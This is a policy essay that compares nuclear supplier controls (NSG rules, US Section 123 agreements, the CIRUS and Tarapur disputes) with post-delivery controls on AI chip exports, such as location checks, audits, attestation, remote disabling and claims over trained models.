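Gheorghe makes the boldest case for controlling supply. She compiled a history of the nuclear trade from sources in eight languages and twenty archives, identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She theorises that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete and the great powers cannot restrain them, because buyers can use rival offers to negotiate lower prices and looser safeguards. When the great powers cooperate, in her account, they can organise suppliers into a cartel with common rules.

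She divides the record into periods:

| Period | State of the nuclear market | Change in states with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense competition | Seven gained them |
| 1975–1990 | The NSG restrains sales | Two gained them |
| 1991–2014 | The United States strengthens the NSG | One gained them, one gave them up |

South Korea shows how the restraint worked. President Park Chung-hee began looking for a nuclear weapon option after the Nixon administration announced in 1969 that Asian allies should do more for their own defence. South Korea approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States persuaded France to withdraw, provided that France was compensated, and Canada threatened to cancel the reactor deal if South Korea went ahead with the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold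 to South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, and by 1981 it had abandoned its attempt to keep a weapon option.

South Korea ratified the NPT in the middle of this campaign. It was still interested in reprocessing after promising to accept full-scope safeguards, and American officials also relied on stopping the sale. A chip exporter might likewise get a safety commitment from a government that still intends to build the AI system the commitment forbids.

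Romania bought some of the nuclear technology it wanted. It had belonged to the NPT since 1970, but its leaders feared that Western suppliers would insist on inspecting everything, including plants Romania had built for itself. In 1978 it bought hot cells (shielded chambers) from a French company that charged less and asked for less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. It then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West. In 1985 Romanian scientists used the hot cells to separate some plutonium from spent fuel, but they could not build a full reprocessing plant without foreign help. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, the new government chose a civilian programme.

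Gheorghe's periods are suggestive, but they differ in many ways besides the nuclear market. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the United States began threatening sanctions later that decade. Only three states acquired weapons after 1974, which is too few to separate the effects of these causes. Her account of Brazil is also in tension with the one given at the Los Alamos workshop. A summary of her book *Market of Doom* presents Brazil as a latecomer that faced coordinated restrictions from suppliers, while the Brazilian officials at the workshop stressed diplomacy and democracy.

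The number of new nuclear states fell sharply after 1975, long before the group adopted the full-scope rule. If Gheorghe is right about the cause, the drop came mostly from suppliers refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make the material for bombs. The closest equivalent for AI would be refusing to sell chipmaking machines, which an exporter can do without asking a buyer to accept any inspections.

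According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp argues that supply controls are failing and that policymakers are wrong to think most countries need imported technology to build a bomb. His main example is the gas centrifuge, which a modest engineering team can develop on its own. Brazil's navy and Pakistan both illustrate his point, though Pakistan also needed stolen designs and foreign parts. Advanced chips are much harder to make than early centrifuges, so his objection is probably weaker for AI chips, at least until more countries can manufacture them.

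Gheorghe expects cooperation between suppliers to weaken as China and Russia challenge the United States. In 2015 Saudi Arabia obtained a research reactor from Argentina by exploiting competition between sellers, and it has since discussed larger purchases with several countries. If Huawei becomes a serious exporter, a government such as Veldara's could exploit competition between AI chip sellers in the same way.

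### Asking for more after the buyer has agreed

Nuclear suppliers have also argued about whether full-scope safeguards are enough. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts an Additional Protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including research, uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared enrichment or reprocessing.

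In February 2004, President Bush proposed that only states that had signed the protocol should be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. Supporters argued that if checking standards had improved, supply conditions should improve too.

Brazil, supported by Argentina, led the opposition in the NSG to making the IAEA's Additional Protocol a condition of trade. It had already accepted ABACC and IAEA inspections, banned military uses of nuclear energy in its constitution and joined the NPT in 1998. It objected that suppliers wanted more while the recognised nuclear powers still had their arsenals. It also worried that wider access could expose its centrifuge designs and submarine programme. The IAEA treats the protocol as voluntary, but a trade condition would in practice remove that choice for any state that needed imports.

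Under the group's 2011 compromise, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Until it has the protocol, it can rely instead on a regional system of accounting and control approved by the IAEA's board, a description that fits ABACC. The compromise did not extend the requirement to ordinary reactors and fuel.

Individual suppliers can still ask for more, but buyers compare their terms with those that others receive. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with the United States. Gheorghe recounts that in 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran allowed Iran to keep enriching, the UAE announced that it no longer felt bound by the restriction. For the same reason, Saudi Arabia has refused to give up enrichment.

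American diplomats also failed to persuade Egypt to adopt the Additional Protocol, an effort Gibbons discusses in a later book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*. Egypt ordered its power reactors from Russia, which did not require the protocol.

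## What a nuclear exporter can do after delivery

Argentina and Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards while they still wanted things from foreign suppliers. A state that already has its reactor is harder to influence, because the exporter cannot send police to take it back. The United States prepares for this before any major sale by signing a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. Officials call it a 123 agreement, after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress tightened in 1978. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists agreements with more than 20 partners, most of which last 30 years.

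A 123 agreement does not commit the United States to sell anything, and each export still needs its own licence. But the agreement attaches duties to whatever American companies later ship. Section 123, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, sets nine requirements for an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state:

1. safeguards on the exported material and equipment for as long as the recipient has them
2. full-scope IAEA safeguards
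3. no use for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose
4. a US right to demand the goods back after certain breaches
5. no passing on of the goods without US consent
6. adequate physical security
7. no enrichment or reprocessing of the material without US approval
8. US approval of any site where the recipient stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium
9. the same duties for anything the recipient builds with sensitive technology from the United States.

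Apart from full-scope safeguards, these duties apply only to American goods and what the buyer makes with them. The president may exempt an agreement from any requirement, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress votes to block it.

The duty to keep safeguards in place has no end date. It applies "irrespective of the duration of other provisions" and continues even if either government terminates the agreement. Older agreements were less clear about this, which led to a long dispute with India.

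### Plutonium from American heavy water

A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. If an agreement covered only the delivered goods, a buyer could run an imported reactor and use the plutonium in bombs. Most of the nine requirements therefore also cover material "produced through the use" of the exports.

India's CIRUS reactor shows how little a promise of peaceful use can achieve without inspections. Canada supplied the reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. India promised both governments that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but nobody inspected the reactor, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

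The State Department explained afterwards that India had mixed American heavy water with its own. It admitted that CIRUS had started up with only American heavy water, and that some of it must have been in the reactor when it made the plutonium for the test. But it said nobody could establish the plutonium's origin "conclusively".

In *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, argued that the United States could claim the same share of a reactor's plutonium as the share of its heavy water that was American. A reactor like CIRUS loses about 0.3 per cent of its heavy water a year. Milhollin put the total loss over 23 years at about 1 tonne out of 19, so unless India had deliberately removed the American water, the United States could still claim all but about one-nineteenth of the plutonium. (The annual rate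 gives a loss of about 1.3 tonnes, which lowers the covered share from 95 to 93 per cent.) In 1974, after ten years of operation by his dates, about 97 per cent of the water would still have been American.

Canada had a claim on all the plutonium because it had supplied the reactor itself. The 123 agreement that the United States and India negotiated in 2007 makes a similar distinction. If the United States supplies only fuel or heavy water, its rights over reprocessing, storage and retransfer apply to a proportional share of what the reactor produces (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007). For example, if an Indian-built reactor held 20 tonnes of heavy water, 6 of them American, and made 10 kilograms of plutonium, the United States would have rights over 3 kilograms.

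The same proportion applies to "subsequent generations" of material, which matters for breeder reactors because they use plutonium to make more plutonium. India fuelled its Fast Breeder Test Reactor with plutonium from CIRUS, and Milhollin argued that the peaceful-use promise also covered the plutonium the reactor produced.

Export conditions are harder to apply to copies of the equipment supplied. India built its first reactor at Madras by copying one that Canada had supplied at Rajasthan. The Indian–Canadian agreement did not forbid this, so India regarded the Madras plutonium as unrestricted. Section 123 now covers plants that a buyer builds with "sensitive nuclear technology". In the US–Indian agreement, the term mainly means technology for enrichment, reprocessing and making plutonium fuel, so a copy of an ordinary power reactor would probably still not be covered.

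The claim to the plutonium at CIRUS made no practical difference. The State Department did not insist on a system for tracking American heavy water after the test, and because there were no inspectors, outsiders could not tell where the plutonium went. India left the reactor off its list of civilian facilities in 2006 and shut it down in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

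### Retransfer consent

Under section 123, a recipient may not transfer American material or facilities to "unauthorized persons or beyond the jurisdiction or control" of its government without US consent. This covers transfers to unapproved companies at home as well as to other countries. As of June 2012, for example, India had given retransfer assurances for several state-owned bodies but not for private companies.

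The US Secretary of Energy handles most requests. The secretary must publish a finding that the transfer will not harm American defence and security, then wait at least 15 days. The secretary must also send Congress a report if another country will reprocess the material, or if more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium will be transferred again.

Kerr and Nikitin trace the first use of this procedure to August 1978, when Japan asked to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States agreed, and approved similar requests until 1988, when a revised agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years of shipments to Europe. This made it easier for Japan to plan its fuel programme, but the United States gave up a regular opportunity to refuse. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) argues that Congress meant these rights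 "to be secured, not given away for the long-term".

Consent can also be difficult to withdraw. The United States gave India advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel at two new plants, on terms set out in the two governments' *Arrangements and Procedures*. The United States may suspend that consent only for a serious threat to its national security or to the physical protection of the plant or its material, and only if suspension is "unavoidable". The decision must be made at the highest level of government. A suspension lasts three months unless extended, and after six months the two governments must discuss compensation for the damage to India's economy. Varnum notes in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* that South Korea wanted a similar blanket consent.

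A recipient that ships the material anyway has broken its agreement, but the United States may not learn of the shipment in time to stop it. The president decides whether the breach is a "material" violation. If it is, section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to that country. The president can also waive this requirement if stopping exports would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security, but Congress has 60 days to overturn the waiver.

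In 2011 a House committee approved a bill that would have extended US consent rights by requiring foreign operators to get permission before letting third parties into plants with American equipment. The Obama administration objected that this would amount to claiming a right to approve IAEA inspectors in other countries.

### Fallback safeguards

IAEA inspections could stop because a state ended its safeguards agreement or made the inspectors' work impossible. Section 123 requires safeguards to stay in place for as long as the recipient holds the goods, so if the IAEA cannot inspect them, someone else must. These replacement inspections are called "fallback safeguards", though Section 123 does not use the term.

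Under Article 10(4) of the US–Indian agreement, if the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and recipient "should consult and agree on appropriate verification measures". The clause sets no deadline and names no substitute inspector. If India rejected every American proposal, the United States could only argue that India had broken its separate promise to maintain safeguards, and respond by ending cooperation.

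According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department gave Congress a firmer interpretation, that the two governments "must enter into arrangements for alternative measures". In its 2008 law approving the agreement, Congress declared that the agreement's terms had the meaning the administration gave them in its authoritative statements to Congress. That helps hold American officials to the firmer reading, but the text India signed uses the word "should".

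India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA adds another uncertainty. Its preamble mentions "corrective measures" India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission described these as "unspecified sovereign actions". State Department officials privately admitted they did not know what the phrase meant, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation*. ElBaradei of the IAEA said the agreement's specific rules on termination overrode such general language. If he was wrong, India might end inspections in response to an American fuel cut-off, and the two governments would have to agree on a replacement for them during that dispute.

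Some Indians still saw the clause as a concession. In *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, Chellaney (2007) listed fallback safeguards and American monitoring of how India used the goods among his main criticisms.

Exporters have long held inspection rights of their own. The United States had safeguards rights over its earlier exports to India, and the IAEA began to administer those rights under a 1971 agreement. The agreement required the two governments to notify the IAEA jointly of every transfer to India and of anything returned to the United States.

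A new agreement with Saudi Arabia gives the exporter a larger role again. President Trump sent it to Congress in August 2026, and it was expected to take effect in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). It does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The administration considers a separate US–Saudi safeguards arrangement an adequate substitute, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), that arrangement appears to cover only the sites where the two countries work together. Fallback inspections would probably have the same weakness, since an exporter's claim to search the rest of the country is much weaker than its clear claim to check its own goods.

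### The right of return

Section 123 gives the United States a right to require the return of its exports, and of plutonium and other special nuclear material made with them, if the recipient "detonates a nuclear explosive device or terminates or abrogates" an IAEA safeguards agreement. An unauthorised sale to a third country does not trigger this right. The American government decides whether to use it. Nicholas Burns, who negotiated with India for the State Department, said in 2007, "it is a choice; it is not automatic".

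In the US–Indian agreement the right has no specified triggers. Either government can invoke it after cooperation ends, whatever the reason, but the procedure is slow:

1. The government that wants to end the agreement gives one year's written notice, with reasons, and the two sides consult.
2. It may stop cooperating before the year is over if it decides that talks cannot resolve the problem.
3. By the date the agreement ends, it must deliver a notice listing the items it wants back.
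4. The governments consult again, and give special consideration to keeping the other side's reactors running.
5. They agree on the quantities, the method of return and the compensation.
6. Before anything leaves, the government demanding the goods pays their fair market value and the costs of removal, and both sides satisfy themselves that the shipment is safe.

The Carnegie Endowment found no other 123 agreement that limited the right of return by setting a deadline for the notice, and warned that a year would give India time to find other suppliers. The duties on safeguards, retransfer and peaceful use remain in force after the agreement with India is terminated, but the article on the right of return does not. If the United States misses the deadline, it can still object to how India uses the goods but can no longer demand them back.

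Indian commentators read the same article very differently. Chellaney thought India had conceded an "unfettered" right to demand a return, and the journalist Varadarajan (2007) wrote that the text "unambiguously" granted it. The grounds for invoking the right are indeed broader than the statute requires, but the procedure matters more in a dispute. If the parties disagree about the price or the method, the agreement provides for negotiation, and no court or arbitrator can impose an answer, so India could delay a return indefinitely.

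The United States has not exercised its statutory right of return in any publicly known case, and it has had few obvious occasions to. India first tested a nuclear device four years before Congress wrote the right into section 123, and it next tested in 1998, five years after its old cooperation agreement expired. As of June 2012, American companies had not started nuclear trade with India under the new agreement, so they had delivered no reactors under it that Washington could demand back.

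### The dispute over Tarapur

The United States built two power reactors at Tarapur in western India in the late 1960s. Under a 1963 agreement, it guaranteed their fuel supply, a promise that other American cooperation agreements reportedly did not contain. India accepted IAEA inspection of the reactors and promised to use them peacefully.

In 1978, Congress changed the terms by requiring full-scope safeguards. India refused them, so the law barred further fuel exports to India after a grace period. India replied that stopping the fuel would break the 1963 agreement and release India from its own duties, including safeguards. The United States had created this problem for itself by changing its law.

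Milhollin thought India was probably bluffing, but rather than test this, the United States arranged in 1982 for France to supply the fuel. The first French shipment arrived in May 1983. Inspections and India's other duties continued. Milhollin suspected that the arrangement violated the 1978 law, because France was carrying out an American promise on America's behalf.

The two governments also disagreed about reprocessing. The 1963 agreement allowed India to extract plutonium from the spent fuel only if the United States found that safeguards could be "effectively applied" at the plant. India argued that the IAEA had settled the matter by agreeing to inspect its reprocessing plant. Milhollin replied that a state could turn plutonium oxide into a bomb in one to three weeks, whereas the IAEA might need six months to investigate a loss and report it. By 1987 the spent fuel contained about 1,300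 kilograms of plutonium, so a measurement error of 1 per cent could hide the loss of 13 kilograms, and an error of 10 per cent could hide the loss of 130, enough for at least 15 bombs.

The most serious disagreement was over what would happen when the agreement expired in 1993. India said all its obligations would then end. By that time Tarapur's fuel would contain about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 225 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The State Department said the safeguards and the peaceful-use requirement would continue for as long as India had the material. The agreement was to remain "in force for a period of thirty (30) years" and had no provision for what came afterwards.

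Milhollin tested India's interpretation by tracing what would happen to one shipment. Uranium sent in 1987 would go into a reactor in 1989, come out in 1992 and cool until about 1993, when India could use its plutonium in bombs. Under that interpretation, the United States would have spent the last years of the agreement supplying bomb material with no lasting restrictions, which it could hardly have intended. Milhollin's reading of the unclear contract is persuasive, but the International Court of Justice could not have heard the case without India's consent.

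India eventually kept Tarapur under inspection through a new agreement with the IAEA, but this did not settle whether safeguards had to continue after the old agreement ended. Section 123 agreements now avoid the question by stating expressly that safeguards outlast the agreement.

### Enforcement without seizure

Milhollin doubted that the United States could recover much from Tarapur even with a clear legal right. One "cannot dismantle and retrieve a reactor", he wrote, and there were too few shipping casks to bring the spent fuel back quickly. The United States also could not take back the training it had given more than a thousand Indian scientists. Heavy water was a better target, because most of India's reactors would have had to shut down if Canada and the Soviet Union had recovered theirs.

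The United States also had a financial claim. India still owed $45.8 million on the American loan that had paid for Tarapur, and a breach would have made the whole sum due at once. If India had not paid, it would have defaulted on its other American aid loans, worth about $2.4 billion. But $45.8 million was a small amount for a government that received about $2 billion in foreign aid each year, and India could have avoided the default by paying it.

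Cutting off new supplies is usually more realistic than getting delivered items back. Section 129 requires a cut-off for more kinds of breach than the right of return covers, including a material violation of safeguards and helping another state to get a bomb. If the recipient has clearly breached its commitments, the exporter can also defend itself against the charge that it broke its own contract. The United States lacked that defense when it stopped Tarapur's fuel because of a new law.

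However, a cut-off only hurts a buyer that still needs something from the exporter. Varnum observed in 2012 that conditions attached to American transfers depend on active trade, while the American share of the nuclear market had fallen steeply. In 2009, Russia initialled an agreement with India under which it would keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended. The United States promised in its 123 agreement to gather friendly suppliers to restore India's fuel supply after a disruption. But Congress's 2008 law makes it US policy to seek to stop other countries from supplying India if American exports end. The two commitments would be hard to reconcile after an Indian nuclear test.

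A public finding of breach can help persuade other suppliers to join a cut-off. Under the NSG's guidelines, members should consult after a nuclear explosion or a violation of safeguards, and should not undermine one another's response while they do. If either side cites a safeguards violation as its reason for leaving the US–Indian agreement, "a crucial factor" is whether the IAEA's board has found non-compliance. But the board needs evidence to make such a finding, and CIRUS had no inspectors to provide it.

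The evidence for a deterrent effect is indirect. In the early 1980s India left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years, because running it on imported heavy water would have restricted it to peaceful use. India could have accepted the water and broken its promise later, so the delay suggests that it took such restrictions seriously. Milhollin believed that India started the reactor in 1983 with heavy water it had either diverted from inspection or bought secretly from China, the only one of the world's four suppliers that did not insist on peaceful use and inspection.

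## What a chip exporter can do after delivery

A power reactor can run for decades, but an AI chip falls behind newer models within a few years. A chip exporter therefore has less time to notice a broken promise, though its customers also have to come back for new chips sooner. Engineers could also help the exporter by designing chips that report their location, prove what software they are running, and stop working without a valid licence. Most of these functions are still in development.

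*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* graded twenty such mechanisms in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that the rest is engineering, with no basic research needed. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype. The lowest grade is "speculative". The grades apply to the nuclear exporter's tools roughly as follows:

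| Nuclear tool | Nearest equivalent for chips | What it depends on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retransfer consent | Reexport licences | Location checks | Near-term |
| Fallback safeguards | Third-party auditors | Site inspection | Currently deployable |
| | | Proof of what software a chip runs, strong enough for a regulator | Requires R&D |
| Right of return | Remote disabling | Licences that lapse | Requires R&D |
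| | Physical recovery | The holder's cooperation | Not graded |
| Claim on material produced | Claims over trained models | Verifiable training records | Requires R&D |

### Reexport licences and the location of a chip

American export rules already have an equivalent of retransfer consent. They cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and some transfers within a country, so a Malaysian company that wants to pass on restricted chips may need permission from BIS. Since November 2026, a data centre may also need a licence when it takes on certain new customers.

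Exporters have difficulty finding out when someone has moved chips without asking. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to US senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server, can show that the chip is near a particular place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit:

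greatest distance in km = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause it. The exporter would want readings from several servers, or a visit, before accusing anyone.

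The system would need only several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The research group CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, although Singapore and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, are less than 20 miles apart. It is not enough to identify a building, an owner or a customer. Location checks can therefore help enforce a condition against diverting chips to other places, but they help enforce a condition on the buyer's conduct only by showing inspectors where to go.

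Part of this already exists in products. The H100 has a protected area that could sign the replies. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips to rent them out (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

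Nvidia's location-tracking system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays together with server readings, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). For comparison, one estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has in effect set its own condition against diversion, with commercial penalties, before any law required it to.

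### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check on chips after delivery. As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

The bill took nineteen months to get that far after its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, saying that the tracking technology existed. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him tracking was feasible. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course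 we can do this", but says they never put it in writing.

By July, lawmakers were trying to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to include the measures in the package, and that leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to vote, but the Act will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

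The March version of the Chip Security Act is looser than the "chip-tracking bill" that news reports often describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the bill's main clause, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

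The bill would allow a signal that the chip sends when it comes online, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or attestations from the company. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, so the clause could require anything from an automatic location check to an annual stocktake.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and an operator who knows the date can prepare. The criticism is fair, and the department could fix the problem by regulation. A more important limit for safety is that the clause covers only diversion, so a chip at its approved address would pass whatever its owner was training on it. The clause also refers to techniques feasible on the date of enactment, which gives manufacturers little reason to develop the more ambitious mechanisms.

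### What auditors can check

Chip exporters have no inspectorate, so third-party auditors would do most of the checking from the start. Fallback safeguards, by contrast, replace an inspectorate that has stopped working.

Counting chips needs no new technology. An auditor can pick serial numbers from the exporter's delivery record and ask to see those chips. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 chips at a site in Veldara have gone missing, which is 1 per cent. If the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

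1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The auditor would need to check about the same number at a site ten times as large if 1 per cent of the chips were missing there too. At eight chips per server, 300 chips would fill fewer than forty servers.

Site visits take a lot of labour and show only what is there that day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say nobody can yet carry out that level, for technical and organisational reasons.

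Auditors can also help check whether a buyer is meeting a conduct condition if they are allowed to see how a data centre uses its chips. To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses, for how long and with what network connections. In tests, software trained on similar measurements identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

The test results for software that detects training runs are less conclusive than they sound. If 50 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag about 95 jobs and be wrong about half of them. Those flags would still give the auditor a useful list of jobs to ask about. The test data also came from data centres whose operators were cooperating.

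Power meters give a rougher indication, because a climate simulation can draw as much steady power as a large training run. No one has published a study of how often a power-based method would raise a false alarm. Infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres, which would help an exporter with a full-scope condition find clusters like Veldara's older one.

A buyer may expel the auditors. The US–Indian agreement provides only for consultation if IAEA safeguards stop. A chip contract could easily be stricter by naming two or three substitute auditors in advance and treating refusal to admit any of them as a breach.

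### Chips that prove what they run

Remote attestation could replace some visits. The chipmaker fixes a secret key in the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and then issues a signed report of what it has loaded. A remote verifier compares this report with a list of approved software. If they match, the verifier can be fairly confident that a genuine chip is running unaltered software, including any meter or location check built into it.

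The H100 can already do this. Cloud companies offer it to customers who want to protect their data from other users of the same machines or from the cloud company itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates further use of these commercial features as near-term. A version that could withstand a hostile government that has the chips still requires research.

A developer might be able to prove something to an exporter about a training run without revealing the model or the data. It could show that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, that it did not use a prohibited data set, or that the run stayed below a limit. Any of these proofs would support a conduct condition. But checks this detailed still require someone to look at the customer's code or data. The protected mode reviewed in the paper also did not cover jobs spread over many chips, and a frontier training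 run can use thousands.

The H100 also has counters that record operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed them for debugging, and the paper suggests adapting them as meters for domestic regulation, where companies have reason to cooperate. For international checks, it suggests using a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure instead. The guard processor would be easier to protect, but everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it, and nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip.

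### Remote disabling and physical recovery

A chip exporter might be able to make its chips useless without retrieving them, whereas a nuclear exporter that wants its goods back has to ship them home.

Most designs rely on a licence that lapses. The chip holds either a digital certificate with an expiry date or a fixed allowance of computing. Before this runs out, the licensing authority signs a renewal and the chip checks the signature. Without a valid renewal, the chip slows down or stops. In one scheme, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed, so 200,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 2,000 licensed ones. The exporter would not need to send a command or even reach the chip, because the licence would run out by itself.

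Intel already sells processors with features it can lock or unlock through its Intel On Demand programme. An off-switch that a determined owner cannot remove is much harder to build. The most detailed design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some logic that the chip needs. Each circuit takes up to about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use up to about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

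The main obstacle is time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the feature would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If the leading companies had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have it between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Exporters could not rely on the feature in chips delivered before then. By then, China or others may also be making competitive chips without it.

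Disabling the chips penalizes a breach but does not detect it, so it can enforce diversion and conduct conditions equally well. Like refusing to sell more chips, it suits breaches that are easy to prove, such as turning inspectors away.

An exporter may be able to take chips back after delivery, since they are much easier to move than reactors or spent fuel. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia can take back chips if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms. If the report is correct, a seller can write a right of return into an ordinary contract and expect a customer to honour it, at least while the data centre is unfinished and the customer wants more chips. But if Veldara's government had broken its promise and was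 protecting the data centre, the exporter would need help from Veldara's own courts and police to recover the chips.

Renting out computing power avoids the problem because the supplier can suspend the customer's account, as cloud companies routinely do. The paper rates this kind of control as currently deployable. However, a customer can move to a provider in a country with fewer rules, and if the rented chips are in Veldara, the government could seize the data centre. Even so, an exporter that in 2026 wanted a dependable way to take back what it supplied would do better to rent out computing power from a data centre in a friendly country than to sell chips and rely on the buyer's promise.

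### Claims over trained models

The United States claims control over plutonium that a buyer makes in an American reactor. A chip exporter could similarly claim control over any model that a buyer trains on its chips, which would let the conditions of a chip sale govern how the buyer develops AI. The buyer might have to test the model before release, or ask permission before giving anyone the weights. BIS's terms for H200 sales to China already include a limited version of this control, restricting who may receive the weights of models that customers train on rented chips.

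To enforce a safety commitment, the exporter has to show which chips produced the model. Researchers have proposed that a developer save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, with a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat a few segments of the run and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. In a version for regulators, the chip's firmware would save the copies and produce a digital fingerprint of each, and inspectors would compare the logs from a sample of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies this as still at the research stage.

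Mixed clusters would cause a dispute that nuclear exporters have mostly avoided. Suppose Veldara trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations on American chips and 14 × 10²⁵ on Chinese ones, so that the American share is 30 per cent. The US–Indian agreement divides plutonium in proportion, but nobody can divide a model that way, so the condition would have to apply to all of it or none of it. A low threshold for the American share would give the exporter control over models to which it had contributed little, while a high one would exempt some models that the buyer could not have trained without the imports.

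The rule on "subsequent generations" of nuclear material is also hard to apply to AI models. Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original, and the result may behave quite differently. If the exporter's claim passed to every adapted version, it would soon cover the work of people who had never dealt with the exporter. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and its users were increasingly adapting models as well as downloading them.

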